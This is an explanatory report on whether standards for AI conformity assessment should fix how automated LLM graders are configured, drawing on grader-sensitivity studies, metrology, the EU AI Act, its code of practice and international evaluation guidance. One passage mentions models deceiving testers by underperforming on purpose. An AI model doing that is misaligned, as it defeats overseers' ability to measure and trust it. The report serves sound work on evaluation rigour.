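# Should Standards for AI Conformity Assessment Specify How Automated Graders Are Elicited?

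## How automated graders work and what conformity assessment needs from them

An automated grader, also called an LLM judge or autograder, is a language model that scores the output of another AI system. Evaluators use graders where a test has no answer key, such as when judging whether a chatbot's reply gives usable instructions for a crime or whether a summary is faithful to its original. *Autorubric* (2026), which sets out a framework for this kind of grading, calls it the default way to evaluate generated text at scale. Automated grading saves time and money. The research organisation RAND notes that expert human grading is slow and expensive, but also that existing automated methods suffer from bias, low robustness and poor agreement with expert judgement, particularly in specialised scientific or safety-critical fields.

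Those faults matter more once a score has legal or commercial consequences. Regulators and standards bodies want AI developers to show that their systems meet stated requirements, and some of the evidence comes from tests scored by a language model. The score depends both on the system being tested and on how the evaluator set up the grader. Regulators and standards bodies can prescribe that set-up, require evaluators to disclose it, or let evaluators choose it and require the grader to reach a certain accuracy instead.

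### From a test item to a score

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a typical evaluation. Six models each answered, once, the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public collection of requests that a safe model should not help with, on topics from chemical weapons to copyright infringement. A grader, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4-6, received each request and answer under a prompt that defined "harmful" as specific, actionable information enabling the behaviour in question. It returned a verdict and a rationale in JSON, a text format that software can read field by field. Software then extracted the verdicts and calculated each model's harmful-response rate, the share of its answers judged harmful.

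Some gradings are lost when software extracts the verdict from the grader's output. Zhang graded every answer under twelve differently worded prompts, and the software could not parse 4.6% of the 28,812 gradings. The wording alone changed the rate of harmful verdicts. Zhang excluded the unreadable gradings and found that the main conclusions held whether they were all counted as safe or all as harmful. The result of a pass/fail test could still depend on how they are counted. If 4.6% of a system's gradings are unreadable and 5% of the rest are harmful, counting the unreadable ones as harmful raises the rate from 5% to about 9.4%.

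A grader's configuration is everything that determines its verdict, and most published results don't mention all of it. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four scales to get 120 different graders for a single rating task. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) scored the same model outputs with eight automated methods from published research, most of them language models.

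| Part of the configuration | Choices that researchers have made |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Zhang used Claude Sonnet 4-6; Wan and colleagues ran four grader prompts on GPT-4o |
| Prompt | Half of Zhang's prompts cast the grader as a safety expert; the other half gave only the task |
| Rubric | The prompts that Wan and colleagues found range from a one-line request to rate harm to a list of rules |
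| Scale | Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 |
| Output format | Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked for a JSON object; one prompt in Wan and colleagues allows only a single number |
| Sampling settings | Wan and colleagues set temperature, which controls randomness, to 0; Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied reasoning effort |
| Rule for combining verdicts | One grader in Wan and colleagues gives five safety scores from 0 to 10, and a mean below 5 counts as harmful |

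These rows include small details that are easy to miss. One prompt that Wan and colleagues tested gives the grader the response without the request that produced it, and another of their graders receives only the first 1,500 characters.

### One harmless response, two scales

Wan and colleagues describe a model that responds to a request for fake news with an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. If an evaluator asks a grader whether this response is harmful, yes or no, the natural verdict is no, and the response does not raise the harmful-response rate.

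Now suppose the evaluator supplies a rubric from 1 to 5, where 1 means that the text could not plausibly hurt anyone, 3 means that it could mislead some readers, and 5 means serious harm. A grader might return 1, or it might return 2 because somebody could copy the headline and drop the disclaimer. A 2 makes the system look slightly worse if the evaluator reports a mean score, but it has no effect if the evaluator counts only scores of 3 and above as harmful.

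The yes/no verdict is no more solid, because it depends on the question. If the question is whether the system did what the user requested, the answer for the headline is arguably yes, because the user wanted fake news and got some. Wan and colleagues call this instruction compliance and distinguish it from harmful consequence. The scoring methods they tested weigh the two differently. A rubric can also leave the case undecided. The 1-to-5 prompt in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) has the grader rate how much harm a response could do "if read, believed, or acted upon by a user". It lists six kinds of harm that don't include misinformation, though it presents the list as incomplete.

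Researchers often adopt such criteria without stating them. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output). Five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the rest used a definition from earlier work or one implicit in the chosen grader.

### Two meanings of elicitation

The prompt, rubric, scale and output format can together be called the grader elicitation, the part of the configuration used to request the verdict. In AI testing, "elicitation" already has another use in "capability elicitation", which means drawing out what the system under test can do by refining its instructions or letting it reason for longer. Testers do this because a model that fails with a clumsy prompt may succeed with a good one.

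The system under test and the grader call for different treatment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the European Union and Japan, accepts in its *Best Practice* guidance that evaluators may have to prompt different models differently to see what each can do. It asks them to keep rubrics and graders the same across the models they compare. Evaluators can tune a grader too, but only to make it agree more closely with a trusted set of labels. Tuning it until the system's score looks right would amount to choosing the result. Rules on grader elicitation could be very strict and still leave testers free to prompt the system under test as they like.

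### Who assesses conformity

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. Assessors are first, second or third parties, depending on their interest in the outcome. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the provider checks its own product, either directly or through a consultant under its control. In a second-party assessment, a purchaser does the checking. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. A provider's own statement of conformity is called a declaration, and a third party's is called a certification. In accreditation, an accreditation body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent.

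Self-declaration is cheaper. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, associates it with cases where a faulty product would do little damage, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it. US rules, however, require independent testing for children's products.

Conformity assessment uses automated graders at the testing stage. ISO/IEC define testing as determining a characteristic of the object "according to a procedure", and when another model scores an AI system, the grader configuration is a large part of that procedure. A provider that assesses its own system therefore also chooses how it is graded, unless the standard constrains the choice. An accreditation body has to decide whether a laboratory grades competently, which is hard if nobody has written down what competent grading involves.

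### What a pass/fail limit does to small differences

A rough grader is enough to tell which of two systems is much worse, but conformity assessment uses the score to decide whether a system passes, and that decision can depend on the cutoff for counting a response as harmful. Wan and colleagues had a grader rate 1,040 responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only the maximum score, as some published work does, gave 1.3%. If a standard allowed a harmful-response rate of at most 3%, the system would fail under the first cutoff and pass under the second, with the same scores. Cutoffs do not always matter this much. A 0-to-10 grader in the same study gave rates between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff applied, because its scores bunched at the two ends.

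Other fields of measurement have a routine for results near a limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the international body for legal metrology, distinguishes the limit on the true value from the limit on the measured value. The margin between them is called a guard band. With a 3% limit, for example, a tester might accept only systems that measure below 2%. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), the same guide under another title, describes the size of this margin as a trade-off between the consumer's risk (accepting a bad item) and the producer's risk (rejecting a good one).

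Guard bands work for sampling error. A count of 48 harmful verdicts in 1,040 fits an underlying rate from about 3.5% to 6.1% at the 95% level, and a tester can set the margin to match. Guard bands work less well for differences between grader configurations. The guide's procedures apply to a property with what ISO/IEC calls "an essentially unique true value". The length of a steel gauge block is such a property, but a joke headline has a degree of harmfulness only after somebody has settled the rubric. The procedures also assume that the tester has already corrected for known systematic effects.

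### Repeatability, reproducibility and agreement

Repeatability is the agreement between results when the same evaluator repeats the same test under the same conditions. The entry *repeatability condition of measurement* in JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology lists these conditions as the same procedure, operators, measuring system and location, over a short time. Testing a grader's repeatability means sending it the same responses again with its configuration unchanged. Language models can vary even at temperature 0, for instance because of how a provider batches requests, so the verdicts may still differ a little.

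Reproducibility is the agreement between results when a different evaluator carries out the test. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) notes that the different measuring systems may also follow different procedures. A second laboratory that gets the same harmful-response rate with its own prompt shows considerably more than one that reuses the first laboratory's prompt, because reusing the prompt shows only that the instructions work in another laboratory. JCGM therefore recommends stating which conditions changed and which did not. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines reproducibility separately.

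Neither property makes a grader right. A bad prompt, faithfully reused, gives the same bad verdicts everywhere, so evaluators also compare graders with human labels. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which the two sets of verdicts coincide. It flatters graders badly when harmful responses are rare. Wan and colleagues' results for OpenAI's Moderation tool, an automated content filter, make a good worked example:

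| | Human label: harmful | Human label: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: harmful | 13 | 45 | 58 |
| Tool: not harmful | 35 | 947 | 982 |
| Total | 48 | 992 | 1,040 |

The tool and the human agree on 13 + 947 = 960 responses, or 92.3%, but the tool missed 35 of the 48 harmful responses. A filter that labelled everything harmless would agree with the human 95.4% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

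κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The human labels 4.6% of responses harmful and the tool 5.6%, and chance agreement is calculated from these rates. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, they would agree on "harmful" for 0.046 × 0.056, or about 0.3% of responses, and on "not harmful" for 0.954 × 0.944, or about 90.1%. Chance agreement is therefore roughly 90.3%. Observed agreement is 92.3%, so kappa is (0.923 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903), or about 0.21. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, which is the score of the filter that calls everything harmless. The best grader in the study, a yes/no prompt with stated criteria, disagreed with the human on 17 responses and had a kappa of 0.81.

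### Three ways to write the rule

A fixed-method requirement makes every evaluator use the same grader configuration. This makes results most comparable between laboratories, but any flaw in the configuration affects all of their results. Under a disclosure requirement, evaluators choose their own configuration but must report it, either to the public or to a regulator or auditor. Disclosure would show whether an evaluator used a cutoff of 3 or 5, but not which cutoff is correct. A performance requirement allows any configuration that reaches a stated accuracy against reference labels.

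Carnahan and Phelps illustrate a similar contrast with water pipes. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter, while a performance standard specifies the pressure that the pipe must withstand. They recommend performance standards where possible because these leave room for innovation. The analogy is limited, though, because their performance standard comes with a test method for checking the pressure, and a grader is part of the test method. Favoring freedom in how people build pipes doesn't automatically mean favoring it in how they test them.

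A performance requirement also has to specify the right kind of accuracy. In the data from Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier (a language model trained to spot harmful answers) and a GPT-4o grader given a scale and stated criteria each agree with the human labels about 97% of the time, but the classifier flags 33 responses as harmful and the GPT-4o grader flags 65. The classifier is more lenient by Vaugrante and Hagendorff's measure, which is the share of a grader's errors that pass bad answers. That share is 21 of 27 for the classifier and 7 of 31 for the GPT-4o grader. A rule requiring 97% agreement would admit both, so a provider that wanted a low harmful-response rate could choose the classifier. The reference labels also need scrutiny, since here they come from a single annotator and Wan and colleagues decline to call them ground truth.

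These options are easy to combine. For example, a standard could fix the rubric and the cutoff but let each laboratory choose its grader model and prompt wording. It could also set separate limits on missed harms and false alarms, measured on a shared set of labelled responses, and require the laboratory to give the auditor the full configuration.

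## What the EU AI Act, its code of practice and European standards require

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has two sets of rules that affect testing, neither of which mentions automated graders. One covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must put these systems through a conformity assessment before selling them, and can use harmonised standards to show that they comply. The other covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models, whose effects could spread across the EU market. These rules involve no conformity assessment. Providers must evaluate their models and answer to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and can rely on a voluntary code of practice. A company that builds a hiring assistant on its own advanced model falls under both sets of rules.

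The two regimes also start at different times. In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk requirements through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing late standards as one reason. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, set out the older timetable for models in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

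| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties for new models |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement for models that were already on the market in August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

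High-risk systems that reach the market before their date generally escape the requirements until the provider significantly changes their design.

### Accuracy and assessment of high-risk systems

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no numerical threshold. It also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Recital 74 adds that providers should declare the expected performance in the instructions for use.

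Article 15's accuracy rule applies to the system on sale. Many high-risk systems, such as those that match faces, give an answer that testers can compare with a known truth, but graders matter for systems that write text. Suppose a provider sells software that summarises job applications and declares that 95% of its summaries are faithful, because a grader passed 950 out of 1,000. If the grader passes a third of the unfaithful summaries and never fails a faithful one, then 75 summaries were unfaithful, not 50, and the true figure is 92.5%. Article 15 sets no limit on this kind of grader error.

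Who checks the figure depends on the type of system. For most listed uses, including hiring and credit, the European Commission's text of *Article 43* prescribes internal control, meaning the provider assesses itself. For biometric systems, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards can choose between internal control and a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. If the standards don't exist or the provider has applied only part of them, it must go to a notified body, unless it has applied common specifications, which are substitute rules issued by the Commission.

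AI systems in regulated products follow the conformity assessment procedure in the law on that product. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. The European Union's Omnibus keeps that option, but only for a manufacturer that has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The text of a harmonised standard can therefore determine whether anyone outside the company examines the grader. If the standard on accuracy does not cover grading, a biometric or product manufacturer could comply with it fully, choose its own grader configuration and assess itself. Providers in the other listed uses assess themselves regardless of what the standard contains.

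The Omnibus also added a list of technology codes that define what each notified body may assess, with a separate code for generative AI systems. A body that wants to assess a text-writing system has to apply for that code. National authorities could use the application to check whether the body knows how to validate a grader, though the list has no such criterion.

### Where the European standards stand

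A harmonised standard has legal force that other guidance lacks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that follows one has a presumption of conformity, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. The presumption starts only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021 to write the AI standards. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness, risk management, data quality and conformity assessment itself. Accuracy is the area closest to grading. The Commission expected CEN and CENELEC to publish the first standards in 2026. In July 2026 the EU legislators still cited the "delayed availability of standards" when they moved the dates on which the high-risk rules apply.

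CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure to save time. A draft normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the most delayed drafts can skip the vote if the enquiry goes well, and the committee will deal with any comments in the next version. If an expert spots a gap in a testing clause during the enquiry, the first edition may therefore still contain it. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

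ISO/IEC 23282, a standard on evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing, is also under development, according to Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. Public descriptions of the European work give no sign that it covers model-based grading. The Commission's ten areas don't mention it, and neither does the abstract of StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a draft guide to how the standards fit together. Because the guide will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) supplements it with a table of the standards that providers may use to demonstrate compliance.

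Outsiders have found the process hard to follow. A European Ombudsman document describes a complainant who met the Commission in January 2025 to ask about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21.

The committee would have had trouble specifying a grader prompt even with more time. In a white paper on European AI standards, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) list immature evaluation practices and randomness in AI behaviour among the reasons AI is hard to standardise. They also argue for a layered approach, because an AI system is usually one component of something larger. By the same reasoning, a standard that covers hiring, credit and medical devices could require a provider to validate its grader, but it could hardly contain a single rubric for all of these uses.

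### The code of practice and the meaning of elicitation

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Read literally, this wording could support a requirement to use a fixed method for graders. But the harmonised standards now in preparation are for high-risk systems, so these providers have no official European protocol to follow.

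*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which is voluntary, fills the gap for now. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the evaluation of advanced models, and Meta is not on the Commission's list. Following the code has less legal weight than following a harmonised standard. The European Union's Omnibus notes that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

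The Safety and Security chapter has detailed rules on elicitation, but they all concern the model under evaluation, and the chapter never mentions graders or LLM judges. The glossary defines "model elicitation" as technical work to "systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects" so that testers can measure their full range. In Appendix 3, which covers evaluations, signatories undertake to use state-of-the-art techniques to guard against drawing too little out of a model and against the model deceiving its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. They must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and also match how customers will use it. The methods listed include giving the model more computing time, more tools or better prompts.

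The glossary makes it hard to apply this to graders. In the chapter, "model" on its own means a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and any other is called an "AI model". A small classifier that scores answers is therefore not a "model" in this sense. A large commercial model used as a grader might be one, but the aim of drawing out full capabilities doesn't fit a grader.

### How the code's rules on rigour apply to grading

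Appendix 3 also requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity is about whether results carry over to the real world. Internal validity and reproducibility offer the best basis for a duty about graders.

Internal validity means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible" in the test setting and free of methodological flaws that could undermine them. A badly worded grader prompt is easily such a flaw. The glossary lists ways to demonstrate internal validity, and several of them suit graders well:

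- Signatories can avoid bias in labelling, "particularly" where people do the labelling, for instance by reporting how far annotators agree. The word "particularly" leaves room for automated labels, and a provider could report a grader's agreement with human labels in the same way.
- They can rerun an evaluation several times while varying parts of it. Zhang's twelve grader prompts are an example of this kind of check, although the glossary's own examples are the strength of prompts and of safety measures.
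- They can inspect the model's outputs in detail, which would expose some of the grader's mistakes.

But these are only examples, so a signatory that used large samples and tested for statistical significance could argue that it had shown internal validity without checking the grader. The AI Office could answer that increasing the sample size doesn't remove a systematic grading error. The chapter supports that answer, since it requires the results to be free of such flaws, but it doesn't specify what evidence about the grader would be enough.

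The code of practice defines reproducibility more narrowly than metrology does, as the ability to get consistent results with the "same input data, computational techniques, code, and model evaluation conditions". A second laboratory following this definition repeats the first laboratory's procedure, presumably including any flaws in the grader prompt, whereas JCGM's metrology definition allows it to use its own procedure.

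Signatories can show reproducibility through peer review, independent repetition or the use of technical standards for model evaluation, or by securely releasing enough of their data, code and documentation to the AI Office. A provider that takes the last route might include the grader prompt in the code, but only the regulator would see it. Signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover the same topics as the chapter, so a good international standard on graders could affect testing under the code before there is a European one.

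The rigour rules apply to the full risk assessment, which a provider must carry out at least before it releases a model. Between full assessments, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations that need not follow Appendix 3. The code gives automated evaluations as an example. Their results can help trigger a full assessment, so if a faulty grader makes a worrying result look harmless, the provider may put off the full assessment that would have exposed the mistake.

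Grading also affects whether a provider can avoid outside evaluation of a model. The code allows this if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and one condition is that the new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks, within a negligible margin. The code doesn't expressly require the same grader configuration for both models. A low score on a test of dangerous skills helps the provider, so it gains from a grader that is too strict and fails correct answers, the opposite of its incentive on a test that counts harmful answers. Signatories do have to allow a wide safety margin for measurement errors, which should discourage this if they apply it to grading.

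### What a Model Report must contain

Before releasing a model, signatories send the AI Office a Model Report. Its section on evaluations must describe how the provider ran them, what tasks they involved, how it elicited the model and "how the model evaluations were scored". The last phrase is the closest the code comes to requiring disclosure about graders.

How much detail the chapter requires is open to argument. "A language model scored each answer against a rubric" describes how an evaluation was scored but omits almost everything that could change the result. The chapter appears to require more, because providers must include any information relevant to understanding the results, and the glossary treats a list that follows "including" as a minimum. The code also ties the level of detail to the size of the risk. There is a strong case for reporting a grader prompt that determines whether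 a model counts as dangerous, but the code initially leaves that judgement to the provider.

The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that others can interpret the results. Five samples can show what a test looks like, but they are unlikely to reveal a grader's errors if those errors are rare. In the data from Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's Moderation tool missed 35 harmful responses out of 1,040. Five random samples from that test would include none of the 35 about 84% of the time, and it would take about 85 samples to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples. If these came with the grader's verdicts, which the code doesn't specify, the Office could have people label the samples and calculate the grader's error rate.

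Providers must also describe in the report how the model has been used, including in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". If a company's new model already grades other models, the AI Office should learn of it, but it won't learn from this item which model graded the new one.

Signatories must update the report after release if they have reason to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. A provider that discovers its grader passed many harmful answers would probably have to reopen the assessment.

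The AI Office normally receives the unredacted report by the day of release, but signatories publish only a summary, and only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. It needs only high-level descriptions of the results, so it can leave out the grader prompt.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped key performance indicators and instead "sharpened the reporting Commitments". A numerical target such as a minimum accuracy for graders would have fitted badly into such a code.

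### What an auditor could demand about a grader prompt today

In December 2026 the AI Office is well placed to obtain a grader prompt from the provider of a new advanced model. A signatory to the code of practice has to keep a detailed description of its evaluations, "including their results and strategies", and supply it on request. The Office's legal powers are broader and also cover companies that have not signed. Article 91 of the Act, as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, lets the Commission request any additional information it needs to assess compliance. If the information it has received is insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

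The Office would have to explain why it needs the prompt. The code makes this fairly easy, because nobody can repeat an evaluation under the same conditions without knowing how the grader was instructed. A provider might object that the prompt is commercially sensitive, but the Act already binds the Office to confidentiality. If the grader runs on another company's model, the provider can hand over its prompt and the model's version number, but the Office can't rerun the grading if that company has withdrawn the version.

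Independent evaluators have a weaker claim to see a provider's grader prompt. The code requires most signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test their models and to give those evaluators adequate access, test sets and past results where appropriate, but it does not list the grader prompt. These evaluators normally run their own tests with their own grader, which gives a useful second opinion on the model. But if their results differ from the provider's, they may be unable to tell whether the grader is the reason.

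The Act's accuracy requirement for high-risk systems doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet use it to demand a grader prompt. Once it applies, the provider must have technical documentation ready for the authorities. Under Annex IV, this includes the testing procedures, the accuracy metrics and signed test reports. A grader prompt fits naturally under testing procedures, but the annex doesn't mention it. Where a notified body is involved, it can ask for further evidence or tests under Annex VII, and it must test the system itself if it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests. It could request the prompt, or grade the same outputs with its own prompt and compare the results.

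Most providers in the listed uses will never be assessed by a notified body, so the first outsider to see their grader may be an authority investigating a complaint. The European Union's Omnibus strengthens that kind of check by giving the AI Office oversight of many systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The Office can order a company to explain its system and to keep relevant data and documents. It can also inspect premises, copy records and appoint outside auditors.

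An auditor who obtains the prompt still has little to judge it against, because neither regime sets a cutoff or a minimum accuracy for graders. Suppose the prompt shows that a provider counted only the maximum score of 5 as harmful, the lenient cutoff in the data from Wan and colleagues. The auditor would have to rely on the regimes' general wording to argue that the evaluation lacked rigour, or that the provider had not shown an appropriate level of accuracy. For advanced models, the provider also defines the risk levels against which it judges the result. The code requires these levels to be measurable and the provider to justify them, so the auditor could at least ask why a score of 4 doesn't count.

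## What NIST, ISO and the international evaluation network say about graders

Technical guidance could supply the criteria for judging graders that the EU's rules lack. The most detailed guidance so far comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 it asked evaluators to check automated graders against human judgments and to keep detailed records of the grading. The US agency NIST has published several drafts on AI testing, and the international standards body ISO is developing a specification for testing systems that write text.

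All of these documents are voluntary, though a government, customer or certifier can make one binding through a law, contract or certification scheme. The Network wrote its guidance to help outside evaluators do good work, not to help authorities check that work. The guidance mostly lists what evaluators "should" do or consider, and few of its sentences would work as pass/fail criteria. The UK's AI Security Institute, which coordinates the Network this year, expects agreement between institutes to make evaluations more comparable (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

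### The same grader for every model

The Network's rule that grading "should always be comparable" requires an evaluator to use the same rubric and grader for every model in a comparison, but it lets different evaluators choose different rubrics and graders. One laboratory could use the lenient cutoff from Wan and colleagues' data and another the strict one, and both would follow the guidance if each applied its cutoff to every model it tested.

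Conformity assessment also differs from the comparisons the Network has in mind, because it usually compares one system with a limit. A limit of 3% means little unless the evaluator grades about as strictly as whoever chose it. To apply the Network's principle, a standards body would have to publish the grader configuration it used to set its limit, or at least a set of labelled responses that shows how strict the grading should be.

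Comparing scores over time is difficult in practice because companies withdraw old models, including those that evaluators use as graders. An evaluator that has kept the original responses can grade them again with the new grader and see how much the scores change. Without those responses, it can't tell whether a change in scores came from the system or the grader.

The Network also asks evaluators to number the versions of an evaluation. A major version marks a significant change in design, a minor version marks an addition or adjustment, and a patch marks a bug fix. An evaluator could reasonably treat a reworded grader prompt as a minor adjustment, or even a bug fix. But Zhang found that wording alone can change the rate of harmful verdicts, so a reader comparing scores from versions 1.1 and 1.2 could easily think the model had become safer when only the grader prompt had changed.

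### Checking the grader against people

The Network asks evaluators to validate automated scores "against human judgements on a representative sample" and describes this as one of the most important procedural differences between human and automated grading. It doesn't say how large the sample should be, how to measure agreement or how much agreement is enough, so an evaluator who finds and reports a kappa of 0.2, which is low agreement, has arguably followed the guidance.

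A representative sample can also provide very little information about how often a grader misses harmful responses. If 5% of a system's responses are harmful, a random sample of 200 contains about ten harmful ones. If the grader misses three of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 7% to 65%. To get a better estimate, the evaluator can have people label extra responses of the kinds most likely to be harmful, then weight the results to match the original proportions.

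The Network also suggests that evaluators use more than one grader or rubric and calculate how far the verdicts agree, although graders that share a blind spot will agree on the same mistakes. It suggests checking the grader for bias (a consistent lean in one direction) and calibration (whether its scores match how often people reach the same judgement).

It also mentions prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of automated ones. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

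corrected rate = grader's rate on the unlabelled responses + (human rate − grader's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose a grader labels 5% of 10,000 responses harmful. People then label another 500 responses from the same system, chosen at random, and find 30 harmful ones (6%). The grader labels 24 of the same 500 harmful (4.8%). Adding the difference of 1.2 percentage points to the original 5% gives a corrected rate of 6.2%. If the grader missed ten harmful responses and wrongly flagged four harmless ones among the 500, the margin of error is about 1.5 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 6%, with a margin of about 2.1 points.

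This method makes the choice of grader less important. A lenient grader gets a large correction and a strict one a small or negative correction, so both give the same estimate on average. A better grader only narrows the margin of error. A standard could therefore leave the grader prompt unspecified and require evaluators to report the corrected rate. They would need fresh human labels for each system, because a grader may make different mistakes on different systems' responses. The labellers would also need a common rubric, since the method corrects the grader towards whatever they consider harmful.

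### Choosing and tuning a grader

Before choosing a grader, evaluators should decide whether to automate the grading. The Network warns that automation can lead them to measure what a machine can score easily instead of the quality they care about. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether medical advice is sound might end up measuring whether it mentions seeing a doctor. Evaluators should also weigh using a language model against using fixed rules in software. A language model's verdicts can vary from run to run, and a program can check a sum or run a piece of code more consistently than a language model can judge it.

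When software can't check a response, the Network recommends grading it with a language model and a detailed rubric. Its glossary defines a rubric as a set of distinct scoring levels, each with explicit criteria, developed with experts in the subject. A request to rate harm from 0 to 100, with no description of what the numbers mean, would not meet that definition.

The Network lets evaluators refine the rubric after seeing early responses, as long as they record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. It also wants them to do this tuning on separate data from the final evaluation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. The split is mainly meant for tuning prompts for the model under test, but it applies equally well to graders. If an evaluator rewrites a grader prompt until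 the grader agrees with people on 100 labelled responses, the agreement on those 100 will probably overstate the grader's accuracy on new ones.

The way evaluators combine results can turn a grader's small error rate into a large error in the final score. Some tests use pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If a grader wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts, independently each time, a model that never solves the task still has about an 18% chance of getting credit for it over ten attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). The Network asks evaluators to choose a method of combining results that suits what they want to measure, and to document it.

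### Records and reports

The Network tells evaluators to keep the full logs of each run, including the grader's. They should also record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompt templates and the scoring configuration. An auditor with access to all this could see why a particular response passed. But the guidance on logs doesn't give outsiders a right to see them.

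Canada's AI Safety Institute goes further on disclosure in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, an ISED post that accompanies the Network's guidance. It asks evaluators who use a language model as a judge to disclose the prompt and model version, how much people checked the verdicts, and why they chose this method. Among the Network's related publications, this is the closest to a disclosure requirement for graders. The institute gives the example of a grader that counts refusals and systematically misclassifies some answers, which people could catch by spot-checking. It also asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, so readers would learn if a company had graded its own product.

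ISED's list of details that should stay private covers dangerous test data, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in a later model's training data. Grader prompts are not on the list, but a prompt could contain such material. For example, a rubric for a question about making a pathogen may have to describe the correct answer. The institute would share different amounts with the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. Under that approach, a laboratory could publish the prompt's general wording and measured accuracy, and show the technical criteria only to a regulator.

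The Network's members agreed that evaluators should report their methods and choices in enough detail for others to replicate the results, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026). They disagreed on how flexible report templates should be. A template with a compulsory field for the grader prompt would be a simple way to require disclosure, but the members haven't agreed on one.

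### Safety tests outside the guidance

The Network's guidance is mainly about capability tests, which measure how well a model can do something. It excludes safeguard testing, where testers try to get past a model's defences, and specifically lists tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests as part of that exclusion. It also excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Evaluators rely heavily on automated graders for both. Although the guidance covers grading in more detail than the other documents, it doesn't cover a test like Zhang's, which counts harmful answers to HarmBench requests.

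Much of the advice would carry over to safety tests. Evaluators can compare a harm grader with human labels just as they would a grader of science answers. But researchers define harm in many ways, whereas experts can usually agree on whether a chemistry answer is right. The guidance doesn't address this added difficulty.

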